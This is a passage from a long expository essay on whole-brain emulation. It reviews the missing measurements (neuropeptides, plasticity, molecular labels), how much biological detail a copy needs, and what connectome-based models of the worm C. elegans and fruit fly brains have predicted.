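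Neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that affect functions such as hunger and motivation, can diffuse past the synapse and act on cells not directly connected to the one that released them. Modeling their effects would require knowing which cells release each peptide, which cells have receptors for it, and how far it spreads. Labels in preserved tissue could help identify these cells. But release and spread have to be measured in living tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues count validated sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

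Glia, which are non-neuronal cells such as astrocytes, appear in the same images as neurons and can be traced the same way, but researchers have not agreed on an equation for how they affect the neurons around them. How much any of this molecular detail matters to a copy is a separate question.

### What antibody labels add and what they cost

An antibody is a protein that sticks to one particular target. Researchers attach a dye to it, wash it through the tissue and see where the dye collects. Expansion microscopy suits this well because it moves proteins apart, which lets antibodies reach them. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled calcium channels, a potassium channel, glutamate receptors and the proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, all in images detailed enough to trace the wiring.

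The number of colours limits how many targets technicians can label at once. *Light microscopy based approach for mapping connectivity with molecular specificity* explains why ordinary staining becomes difficult beyond about four targets. To label more, technicians stain the tissue, image it, strip off the antibodies and repeat. *Multiplexed expansion revealing for imaging multiprotein nanostructures in healthy and diseased brain* reports labelling more than 20 proteins in one specimen this way.

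If each round uses one colour for the tissue's structure and three for proteins, imaging 21 proteins takes seven rounds. For a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, LICONN's microscope would need more than 45 hours to image all seven rounds, plus time for staining and washing. The data also grow with the number of colours. A human scan in 30 colours, with 10-nanometre voxels, would fill about 72 zettabytes before compression, more than four times the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Later rounds could use larger voxels to save time and storage, since they only have to match a label to a synapse that an earlier round has mapped.

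The images from different rounds of staining must also line up. Sneve and Piatkevich (2022), in *Towards a Comprehensive Optical Connectome at Single Synapse Resolution via Expansion Microscopy*, regard the precision this requires as a practical limit on repeated staining. In the 20-protein study, the typical misalignment between rounds was 39 nanometres, or 25 with the strictest protocol. LICONN's labels for the two sides of a synapse were about 150 nanometres apart, so an error of 39 nanometres would usually leave a protein on the correct side. But the thinnest axons are only slightly wider than that, so the same error could place a protein in the wrong axon.

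Software can replace some of the staining. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a neural network on about 13,650 labelled synapses to predict the locations of two synaptic proteins from the structural image alone. On tissue outside the training set, it detected whole synapses with an accuracy of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. They tried this only with excitatory synapses, which are easier to recognise from their structure. The method cannot detect a molecule that leaves no visible trace in the structure. Even a direct label shows only where a protein is, and two channels that look identical under the microscope may open at different voltages because of small chemical changes.

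### Fast signals and slow changes

Everything in the two-neuron example happens within a fraction of a second, and some changes in synapses are nearly as fast. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, a synapse has a limited supply of resources, each spike uses a fixed fraction of what is left, and the supply recovers over time. If each spike uses half and there is no time for recovery, the second response is 50% as large as the first and the third is 25% as large. If each spike uses a tenth, they are 90% and 81%. These effects fade within seconds, and researchers can measure them in a living slice of brain tissue by stimulating one cell several times and recording from another.

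Learning depends on changes that last for hours, days or longer. A common model is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the change in a synapse's strength, Δw, depends on the time between the two cells' spikes, Δt:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sending cell fires first

Δw = −A₋ e^(−Δt/τ₋) if the receiving cell fires first

A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋, typically tens of milliseconds, determine how close together the spikes must be. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this rule does not capture the effects of bursts or firing frequency, so newer models include several spikes at once or track calcium inside the cell. Cells also adjust to their overall level of activity. In *Prolonged Activity Deprivation Causes Pre- and Postsynaptic Compensatory Plasticity*, slices of cortex that researchers silenced with a drug for days had larger but fewer excitatory synapses.

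To measure a rule of this kind, researchers need a synapse's strength before and after a period of activity, and a record of that activity. High-resolution imaging destroys the tissue, so it gives only one measurement of each synapse. Suppose a scan shows that the synapse from A to B produces a rise of 5 millivolts. The scan would look the same whether each pairing of spikes adds 0.1 millivolts or 0.01, but after 20 pairings the rise would reach 7 millivolts in the first case, enough to make B fire, and only 5.2 in the second, which would leave B silent.

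Methods that keep the tissue alive have other limits. Light microscopes can follow the same neurons in a mouse for months, but they cannot resolve details smaller than about 0.5 to 1 micrometre, which is too coarse to measure most synapses. Patch clamping measures synaptic strength directly, but usually only in a few cells and for short periods.

This problem may be easier than measuring strengths. Each synapse has its own strength, which reflects that person's history, but many synapses of the same type may follow the same rule. Researchers could then work out the rules from other brains and apply them by cell type, without measuring them in the person they wanted to copy. They would still have to find out how much the rules vary between people, and whether a synapse's recent history changes how it responds next.

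A copy with accurate fast signalling and no plasticity could act but not learn. In principle, it could follow a conversation for as long as its ongoing activity kept track of what had been said, but it would not remember the conversation afterwards. It would also lack the slow adjustments that keep a real brain's activity within a normal range, so small errors in its parameters would go uncorrected. Adding the wrong plasticity rules could be worse, because simple rules that strengthen synapses between cells that fire together can cause runaway growth in synaptic strength, which could overwrite the memories the scan captured.

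### Whether the wiring determines the activity

The missing parameters matter because a connectome can be compatible with more than one pattern of activity. The two-neuron example shows this, and *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes theoretical work that reaches the same conclusion for larger networks. A more useful question is how many neurons researchers must record to work out what the others are doing.

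Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of simulated networks. The teacher network represented a brain. The student network had the teacher's wiring but not the parameters of its neurons, such as each neuron's gain (how steeply its output rises with its input) and bias (its tendency to be active without input). The researchers adjusted the student's parameters until its activity matched the teacher's in a small sample of neurons, then compared the activity of the remaining neurons. They used several teachers, including one based on the connectome of a movement circuit in the fruit fly larva and another based on the connectome of the adult fly's system for tracking which way its head points.

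With only a few recorded neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance, but it failed without the wiring. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, and not on the size of the network. If a thousand neurons only ever rise and fall in combinations of five patterns, a few well-chosen recordings can show how strong each pattern is at any moment, and the wiring helps determine what the other neurons are doing. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most informative to record.

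This is encouraging for brain emulation, because wiring maps are likely to cover whole mammalian brains long before recordings do. But the student had its teacher's exact wiring, whereas a scan of a human brain would contain tracing errors and only rough estimates of connection strength. Real brains also have neuromodulators, which can change a neuron's gain from one hour to the next. And brain activity may be low-dimensional only within a particular task. A recording of someone reading could reveal a lot about the brain's activity during reading but little about circuits that were quiet at the time.

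### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the student's parameters by optimisation, and researchers can use the same approach with real data. They fix the wiring, guess initial values for the unknown parameters, run the model and calculate its error, usually the squared difference between its activity and the recordings. They then work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, adjust all the parameters to reduce it, and repeat. This is gradient descent, the method used to train most modern AI systems. When spikes make the equations discontinuous, researchers need approximations or other search methods.

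A model's unknown parameters can also be trained on a task instead of a recording. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used measured wiring for 64 cell types and trained the unknown parameters until the model could detect motion. They found that this strategy is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains. The strategy also requires knowing what the circuit is for. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete says the challenge will be to extend such methods to a whole brain, since nobody knows what most of its circuits do.

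Another option is to learn how structure relates to function. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting structural and functional data from small animals, training a model to predict a neuron's parameters from its shape, synapses and molecules, and then applying the model to larger brains. Its predictions would be least certain for cell types and molecules that the small animals lack, so a human emulation would probably also need recordings from human tissue removed during surgery.

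A successful fit shows that the model matches the data used to train it, and tests on held-out data show whether it also works under similar conditions. Neither guarantees that the parameters are right. In the two-neuron example, B fires on every fourth spike from A with a rise of 7 millivolts and a time constant of 20 milliseconds, but also with a rise of 6 millivolts and a time constant of 40 milliseconds. If A slows down to one spike every 15 milliseconds, B stops firing with the first pair of values but fires on every fifth spike with the second. A researcher who had recorded B's spikes only at the original rate could not tell which pair was correct.

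The best remedy is to push the brain into states it would not reach by itself. In optogenetics, researchers add genes for light-sensitive proteins to neurons so that they can switch chosen cells on or off with light and see how others respond. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* used this to test networks fitted to recordings from the cortex. Generic networks could reproduce normal activity but were poor at predicting the effects of switching cells on or off. Networks with some realistic constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, did better, so knowing more of the biology helps most in predicting states that the training data don't cover.

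Such experiments are routine in mice and flies, but in a person they would mean altering the genes of living neurons across the brain. A human emulation would have to rely mainly on passive recordings and rules learned from other brains. If the recordings came from a calm volunteer in a laboratory, the model could pass every test there and still respond wrongly to panic, hunger or grief.

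## How much biological detail is enough

An emulation can leave out any biological detail that doesn't affect the behaviour its builders want to copy. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, which details can be left out is one of the field's central open questions. The answer determines how many of the missing measurements researchers would have to make.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom set out 11 levels of detail, adapted from a list that John Fiala proposed at their 2007 workshop. Each level from 4 to 10 adds to the one before it.

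| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI programs |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole brain regions, connected in the pattern typical of the species |
| 3. Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons, and their connections |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes, and the changing state of each synapse |
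| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the separate parts of each cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes are inside the cell |
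| 10. Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The leaky integrate-and-fire model belongs to level 4 and the Hodgkin–Huxley model to level 5. Finer models require less understanding than coarse ones, but more data and far more computing power. Coarse models require more understanding because someone has to know what a brain region computes before writing a program to replace it.

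In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus appeared to be that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, though later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala considered level 4 the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, while others put it at level 5. The roadmap thanks only 13 participants by name, several of them philosophers, so the poll is weak evidence of what neuroscientists generally believed, even in 2007.

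### When a finer level can be ignored

A level of biological detail is enough if a model can predict what happens at that level without tracking the level below. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent fluids lack it, but lasers have it, and so do computers, because their circuits treat each continuously varying voltage as a 0 or a 1.

One possible cut-off is the synapse, if a simple rule for its strength and signals can stand in for its chemistry. Another is to model concentrations instead of single molecules. Chemists can usually do this because the molecules' random movements average out. If a small region contains N molecules on average, the actual number typically varies by about √N, which for a million molecules is 0.1% of the total.

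Synaptic spines are so small that random variation in the number of molecules may matter. A spine with a volume of 10^−16 litres would contain about 60 molecules of a substance at a concentration of one micromole per litre, and that number would typically vary by about eight, or 13%. Sandberg and Bostrom cite modelling work in which chemical switches that are stable in larger volumes become unreliable below 10^−15 litres. An emulation might therefore have to include this randomness, but perhaps only its statistics and not the position of each molecule.

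Small events can also have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom mention an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed. This counts against models that represent only the average activity of large groups of neurons, but it is compatible with any model that represents neurons individually.

### The case for coarser models

Brains can withstand a great deal of disturbance. Synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter after a spike. People have recovered from comas, and from near-drowning in water so cold that their brain activity temporarily stopped. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) argues that long-term memories do not depend on continuous brain activity, because they survive this procedure. A scan could therefore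 miss the brain's activity at the moment of death and lose only the most recent memories.

A model's errors can do harm even if the brain tolerates noise, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 equally strong inputs and a scan misjudges each by about 10%. If the errors are independent, the total is off by only about 0.3%. But if the scan underestimates every input by 10%, the total is also 10% too low. The brain's own noise is mostly independent, while a mistaken rule for converting synapse size into strength would produce errors in the same direction.

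Simple equations can also reproduce much of what neurons do. Sandberg and Bostrom include a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich in which a model with two variables matched 21 features of real neurons' firing. The Hodgkin–Huxley model matched 19 but needed about 90 times as much computation, and the basic integrate-and-fire model matched three. The comparison left out dendrites and synapses, which provide some of the strongest arguments for finer models.

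Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, distinguish details that limit which algorithms a brain can use from details that only help it run them. For example, a computer's memory limit rules out some programs, while the chemical treatment of its silicon is essential to the chip but doesn't restrict which programs it can run. They think most biological details are of the second kind. Artificial networks with no ion channels, dendrites or glia often develop units that respond much like real neurons when they learn to perform tasks.

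The match improves when researchers add a few simple constraints, such as that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses energy. For example, two neurons that represent two independent quantities could each carry a mixture of both. Under these constraints, they usually use the least energy when each carries only one, an arrangement that is also common in real brains.

Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated", partly because nobody knows which algorithms the brain uses for vision and many other tasks. The thesis also concerns algorithms that many brains share. Two people may remember routes in the same way but know different cities, so the argument gives more support to coarse models of human ability than to coarse models of a particular person.

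### Different circuits with the same rhythm

The best-known evidence that exact parameters may not matter comes from the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed, repeating order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified model of this circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They chose five versions each of two neurons, six of the third, and five or six strengths for each synapse, then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

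About 20% of the circuits fired bursts in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. All 15 fell within the normal range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. Across these circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from no connection to one strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed, while the seventh had to be weak.

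A copy of this circuit could therefore have many wrong numbers and still produce a normal rhythm. But choosing the numbers at random would fail about 98% of the time, because the rhythm depends on how the values fit together. Suppose a circuit works only when one conductance is twice another. Conductances of 1 and 2 would work, as would 5 and 10, but 1 and 10 would not, even though each number appears in a working circuit. Knowing the normal range for each synapse would hardly help, since the successful circuits covered almost the whole range. If a brain contained just two such independent circuits, random choices would get both right about once in 2,000 attempts.

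Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, tested how much error rhythmic circuits tolerate. They built 100 models with similar rhythms but different parameters, then changed each model's parameters by random amounts. Larger changes broke the rhythm more often, and changes to the neurons' ion channels did more damage than changes to their synapses. Each model had 27 channel conductances and only seven synaptic ones, which could explain part of the difference, but the difference also appeared when the researchers varied conductances two at a time in two of the models. The rhythm survived in 49 to 61% of the combinations for pairs of ion channels and 62 to 94% for pairs of synapses.

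This is inconvenient for brain emulation, because scans reveal the sizes of synapses much better than the properties of ion channels. Fournier and colleagues caution that the result from the lobster circuit, where all the synapses are inhibitory, may not hold in the cortex, where many are excitatory. Models with the same rhythm also differed in how well they withstood changes, so two copies could behave identically under normal conditions but respond differently to a drug or an illness.

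### Computation inside dendrites

Many level 4 models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, wherever on the cell they arrive. A real dendrite can do more than add. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review, describes a modelled dendrite that responds to input X or input Y but not to both together. A point neuron cannot do this. Suppose the two inputs have strengths w_X and w_Y, and the neuron fires when its total input exceeds a positive threshold θ. To respond to each input alone, it needs w_X > θ and w_Y > θ. Then w_X + w_Y > 2θ > θ, so it also fires when both arrive.

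Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network had to be to imitate it. They sent random synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from the rat cortex and trained networks to predict its spikes to the nearest millisecond. A network needed only one hidden unit to imitate a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, but seven layers of 128 channels each, or 896 in total, to imitate the detailed cell. About 99% of the time, this larger network gave a higher spike probability to a moment when the cell fired than to one when it did not.

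Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor. The current through them depends on the local voltage, which nearby synapses help set. Several synapses active together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same number scattered over the cell. So the position of each synapse matters, but a wiring map already records it.

The size of the network depended partly on its design. The original network had about 10 million adjustable parameters. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed a network with slowly fading internal memories, similar to the changing voltages and chemical levels in a real cell. It matched the same detailed model with about 53,000 parameters, and a version that grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed only about 8,000. Performance fell considerably when they removed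 the part that combined inputs nonlinearly, so the smaller network does not show that a point neuron is detailed enough.

Both groups imitated a computer model rather than a living cell, which may contain complications the model omits. Their results also offer some support for scale separation. The network built by Beniaguev and colleagues ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model because it did not calculate the currents through each part of the cell. Similarly, an emulation might only need to reproduce what dendrites do, without representing all their ion channels. Its builders would still have to study those channels first to learn what the simpler version should do.

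### Small chemical changes

Chemistry can change how a circuit behaves without changing its wiring. In the earlier two-neuron example, neuron B never fired when each of A's spikes raised its voltage by 5 millivolts. If a neuromodulator increased the effect of each spike by 20%, to 6 millivolts, B would fire on every ninth spike. When a cell is near its firing threshold, a modest error in modeling the chemistry can determine whether it takes part in a circuit.

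Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation would probably have to include all the interactions between neuromodulators and neurons, because these are known to affect mood, learning and perception. They cite a list of 272 signalling substances with known receptors in the body. Hormones and other signals from the body also reach the brain and produce sensations such as hunger. An emulation that left these signals out might have abnormal moods, or moods that no longer responded to its circumstances, even if it reasoned normally.

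The chemistry that forms a memory may differ from whatever stores it. Drugs that stop cells making proteins disrupt a new memory if an animal receives them during training or soon afterwards. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, they have no effect on recall if given six or more days later. An emulation might therefore retrieve old memories without simulating protein production, but it would need some substitute for that process to form lasting new ones.

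Some stored information may also be hard to see in the wiring. Many synapses are "silent" because they lack AMPA receptors, another type of glutamate receptor, and stimulation can switch them on. They look the same as working synapses under an electron microscope, so a scan without molecular labels would give them the wrong strength. When researchers cool mature neurons from the hippocampus, dendritic spines disappear and then reappear in the same places on rewarming, so something other than the spine must preserve its location.

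None of this requires an emulation to track every molecule. Many chemical signals change over seconds or longer and spread through a region, so a model could represent them as concentrations, updated much less often than voltages. About 200 chemical species take part in synaptic plasticity, but Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that many may be parallel ways of carrying out a few core functions. They expect a handful of variables per synapse to cover most observed plasticity. If so, the chemistry would make an emulation harder to build, mostly because researchers would have to measure its effects, but the emulation would not need the molecular detail of level 10.

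### Quantum proposals

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that the brain uses quantum computation, possibly in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Quantum computation depends on superpositions, in which a system is in a combination of several states at once. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence.

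Tegmark (1999) calculated in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* that superpositions in the brain would last between 10^−20 and 10^−13 seconds. The brain processes he considered take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hameroff and two colleagues agreed that superpositions of firing and non-firing neurons are unlikely, but objected that Tegmark's microtubule calculation addressed a different model from theirs.

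That leaves the microtubule proposal open in principle, but its supporters still have to show that such states last long enough and affect behaviour. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that quantum effects in the brain went beyond ordinary chemistry. If the proposal were correct, an emulation might need a quantum computer, since an ordinary one could not track so many superpositions.

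### Minimal brain emulations and digital twins

Sandberg and Bostrom's levels form a single scale, but a model can be detailed in one respect and crude in another. Zanichelli and colleagues instead grade models on seven scales: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail within each neuron, neuromodulation and time resolution. The wiring scale, for example, runs from artificial connections to a complete and verified connectome. They use these scales to define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must include to count as an emulation rather than a simulation.

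One plasticity scale runs from a completely static network, at the pure simulation end, to a network whose connections grow and disappear, at the full emulation end. A model with fixed synapses might match a brain's activity for a few seconds, but it would lack the changes by which the brain learns.

Digital twins, such as the one the Stanford initiative aims to build, are instead fitted to recordings of brain activity, and their internal connections usually do not have to match a map of the real ones. Such models can be very useful. Whittington and Dorrell note that researchers have used artificial networks to design stimuli that strongly excite particular neurons, which is a demanding test of a model's predictions.

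The lobster circuits show why a close fit is not enough to make a digital twin an emulation. Hundreds of thousands of parameter sets produced a normal rhythm, so a recording of the rhythm alone could not identify which set matched a particular lobster.

### What neuroscientists believe

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They invited researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and people whose work appeared at Cosyne, a computational and systems neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses, 230 of them complete. Only 33 came from the memory specialists. The response rates were 12% for the specialists and 7% for the conference group, so the results may not represent the field, although the invitation did not mention brain emulation.

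About 70% of the survey's respondents agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. But a majority also thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would, in at least some cases, require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules. These answers are compatible if molecules are sometimes the only reliable evidence of a synapse's strength. Most respondents ruled out only details at the scale of atoms and below.

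Respondents disagreed more about whether structure is enough. About 46% thought it possible in principle to read at least one specific memory from a complete static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, and 32% did not. For a brain preserved by an existing chemical method under ideal conditions, the median estimate of the chance that it would retain enough information to decode some memories was 41%, but few answers were near the median, and they clustered around 10% and 75%.

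Survey respondents then estimated the chance that an emulation could, in theory, reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40% if researchers had a structural map of that animal's brain but recordings only from other members of its species, and 62% if they had also recorded from the same animal's brain cells. Respondents evidently thought that structure leaves out something important about an individual, and that recordings from that individual could supply part of it.

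The median respondent gave a 50% chance of a first emulation by about 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human, and a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. The survey required an emulation's behaviour to be indistinguishable from the original's, and this high standard may explain why even the worm seemed so distant. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, one of whose researchers co-authored the 2025 report on brain emulation, said a human emulation was probably a few decades away.

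### Three targets

The necessary detail also depends on what the emulation is for. A general problem-solver requires a working human brain, but not any particular person's. Average parameters for each type of cell might be enough if they work together, and the builders could correct some errors by training the emulation on tasks. The evidence for coarse models is most relevant to this use. Level 4 with a simplified model of dendrites is a reasonable guess, but the emulation would also need plasticity to retain what it works out, or its use would be limited.

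Copying a particular person is harder because averages cannot supply that person's memories. It would require measuring the strengths of individual synapses, including which ones are silent. Sandberg and Bostrom define an individual emulation as one whose activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's, and they expect it to retain most of the person's memories and skills. A copy could meet that definition and retain those memories and skills, but still have a different temperament.

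To preserve a person's long-run motivations, a copy must also change as the person would. Mood, hormones and learning affect what people come to want, and the processes involved can be very slow. Dendrites grow and retract over months, and a few brain regions gain new neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could ignore new neurons if it only had to be faithful for a few days, but an emulation meant to run for decades might have to include them.

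Slow errors would be easy to miss. Suppose a slightly wrong learning rule strengthened one of the copy's desires by 0.1% a day compared with the original person's. Nobody would notice after a day of tests, but after a year the desire would be about 44% stronger. Even a perfect copy would gradually change as it had new experiences, so researchers would need to distinguish those changes from the effects of the faulty rule. They could not do this by comparing the copy with the original person a year later, because the scan would have destroyed the original brain.

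## What worm and fly models have shown

Worms and flies are the best available test of how much detail an emulation needs, because researchers can map their whole nervous systems and switch neurons on and off in living animals. The strongest evidence for a model is that it correctly predicts the results of experiments not used to build it, since a model with the wrong parameters can still match its training data.

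### The worm after four decades

The worm *C. elegans* has had a wiring map since 1986, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of it. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* reports more than 25 years of failed attempts. The map was part of the problem. It listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that its makers combined data from five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. It therefore described a typical worm rather than any individual one. Later maps of individual worms show that even genetically identical animals differ in some of their synapses.

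Missing measurements were a bigger problem. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to model the whole animal, from its ion channels to its crawling. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team had to use values from other species. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons drive the muscles but receive no signals back from the body.

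Researchers can now record from about half of the worm's neurons at once and stimulate them one at a time. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), an essay in favour of modelling small brains in full, argues that the resulting datasets are still too small to support a model of the whole worm and come from different worms. If a modeller combines one worm's wiring with another's activity, a mismatch could come from an error in the model or a difference between the animals.

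### Comparing the wiring with measured signals

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the worm's wiring predicts where signals go. They bred worms whose neurons responded to purple light and glowed more brightly when active. They held each worm still, used the light to stimulate one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), stimulating one neuron changed the activity of the other, judged by a deliberately strict statistical standard.

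The team then predicted the responses from the wiring. Their model took the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign from the genes active in each cell, and it followed signals along every route through the network. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, the model's R² was below zero, which means its squared errors added up to more than if it had guessed the average response every time.

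When the researchers adjusted the strengths and signs of the model's connections to fit the measurements, without adding any connections, the agreement improved but remained poor. Some signals bypassed the wiring altogether. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet stimulating it activated several neurons that the model predicted would stay silent. In mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, these responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that appeared to communicate only in this way, and some of the signals arrived in less than a second.

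The added genes made the worms sluggish, so their signalling may not have been normal, and the wiring model relied on assumptions about timing that could be wrong. But some of the disagreement doesn't depend on any model, because in many pairs of neurons joined by a synapse, one neuron didn't respond when the researchers stimulated the other.

Neuropeptides spread by diffusion, which suits a tiny animal. Randi and colleagues note that the larger size of mammalian brains might limit such signals, but a worm emulation would have to include them. Modellers could start from the 461 known pairings of a worm neuropeptide with a receptor it activates.

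### A worm that swims towards food

BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in December 2024, connects a detailed model of worm neurons to a simulated body and surroundings. The team started with the shapes of the neurons, models of their ion channels, electrical recordings from single cells, the connectome, and recordings of network activity. According to *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, these data produced a model with the right structure but unrealistic activity. The team then adjusted the strengths and signs of the model's connections until the activity looked realistic.

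The neurons drive 96 muscles in a soft body that pushes against a simulated fluid. As the worm moves, the concentration of food around it changes, which alters the input to its neurons and therefore its next movement. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, a summary from the team's institution, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes the model as covering all 302 neurons, but the paper itself gives 136, chosen for their known roles in sensing and movement. That is 45% of the worm's neurons, half the share Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole-brain model.

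BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's zigzag path, an advance on models whose neurons receive no input from the body. Its realistic neural activity is weaker evidence because the team fitted the connections to produce it. The team also altered connections in the finished model, which changed its movement. Someone would have to make the same changes in living worms to learn whether those connections have the same effects there.

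The model also has no way to learn. Real worms learn to approach smells that came with food and avoid smells that came with harm. BAAIWorm would respond to a smell the same way no matter how often it had come with food.

### A fly brain with one kind of neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used far less biological detail but covered almost the whole brain. They combined the FlyWire connectome with a prediction of each neuron's neurotransmitter, and simulated all 127,400 neurons using the leaky integrate-and-fire equation with the same settings. The number of synapses between two neurons determined how strongly one affected the other. Most settings came from earlier work on flies. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse, so the model used one number in place of the tens of millions of separate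 strengths that a full model would need.

In the model, a neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. Each active synapse adds 0.275 millivolts to an input that fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and the neuron's voltage follows this input with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. One spike arriving through 100 excitatory synapses would therefore raise a resting neuron by about 4 millivolts. The neuron must rise by 7 to fire, so further spikes would have to arrive soon afterwards.

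The team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 runs when the team shuffled those strengths among the connections. The signal therefore depended on the measured wiring, not just on the network's size.

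They then used the model to predict which of 106 neuron types in and around the brain's feeding centre would activate MN9, and tested the predictions by switching on each type with light in living flies. The table gives the number of neuron types with each result when the model's neurons fired 50 times a second.

| Model's prediction | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Activates MN9 | 10 | 1 |
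| Does not activate MN9 | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting no effect every time would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, with only one false alarm.

The model also made new predictions. Researchers had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to weakly salty food, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. When the team activated them in flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often for weak sugar but not for strong sugar, as the model had predicted. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, recordings confirmed the model's prediction that one group of touch neurons would strongly activate a particular cell and another would not, even though both connect to it directly.

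Some of the model's errors have likely explanations. Every neuron in the model is silent until it receives input, so an inhibitory neuron activated on its own has nothing to suppress. The model therefore missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed a cell type called Usnea, which may rely on neuropeptides, the kind of chemical signal that bypasses the wiring in the worm. When the team blocked neuropeptide processing in Usnea cells, feeding fell just as it did when they silenced the cells.

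The successes are evidence that a coarse level of detail is enough for short reactions that run from a sense organ to a muscle. They are much weaker evidence about behaviour that depends on hunger, arousal or past experience, because the model includes none of these.

### A visual system trained to see motion

As described in the earlier discussion of missing parameters, Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model of the fly's visual system on a task. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. To limit the unknowns, the researchers assumed that all neurons of a type share the same time constant and resting voltage, and that all synapses from one type to another are equally strong. That left 734 parameters, which they fitted by showing the model film clips and rewarding accurate estimates of how each part of the image was moving. They used no recordings of neural activity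 in training, so they could use all the recordings for testing.

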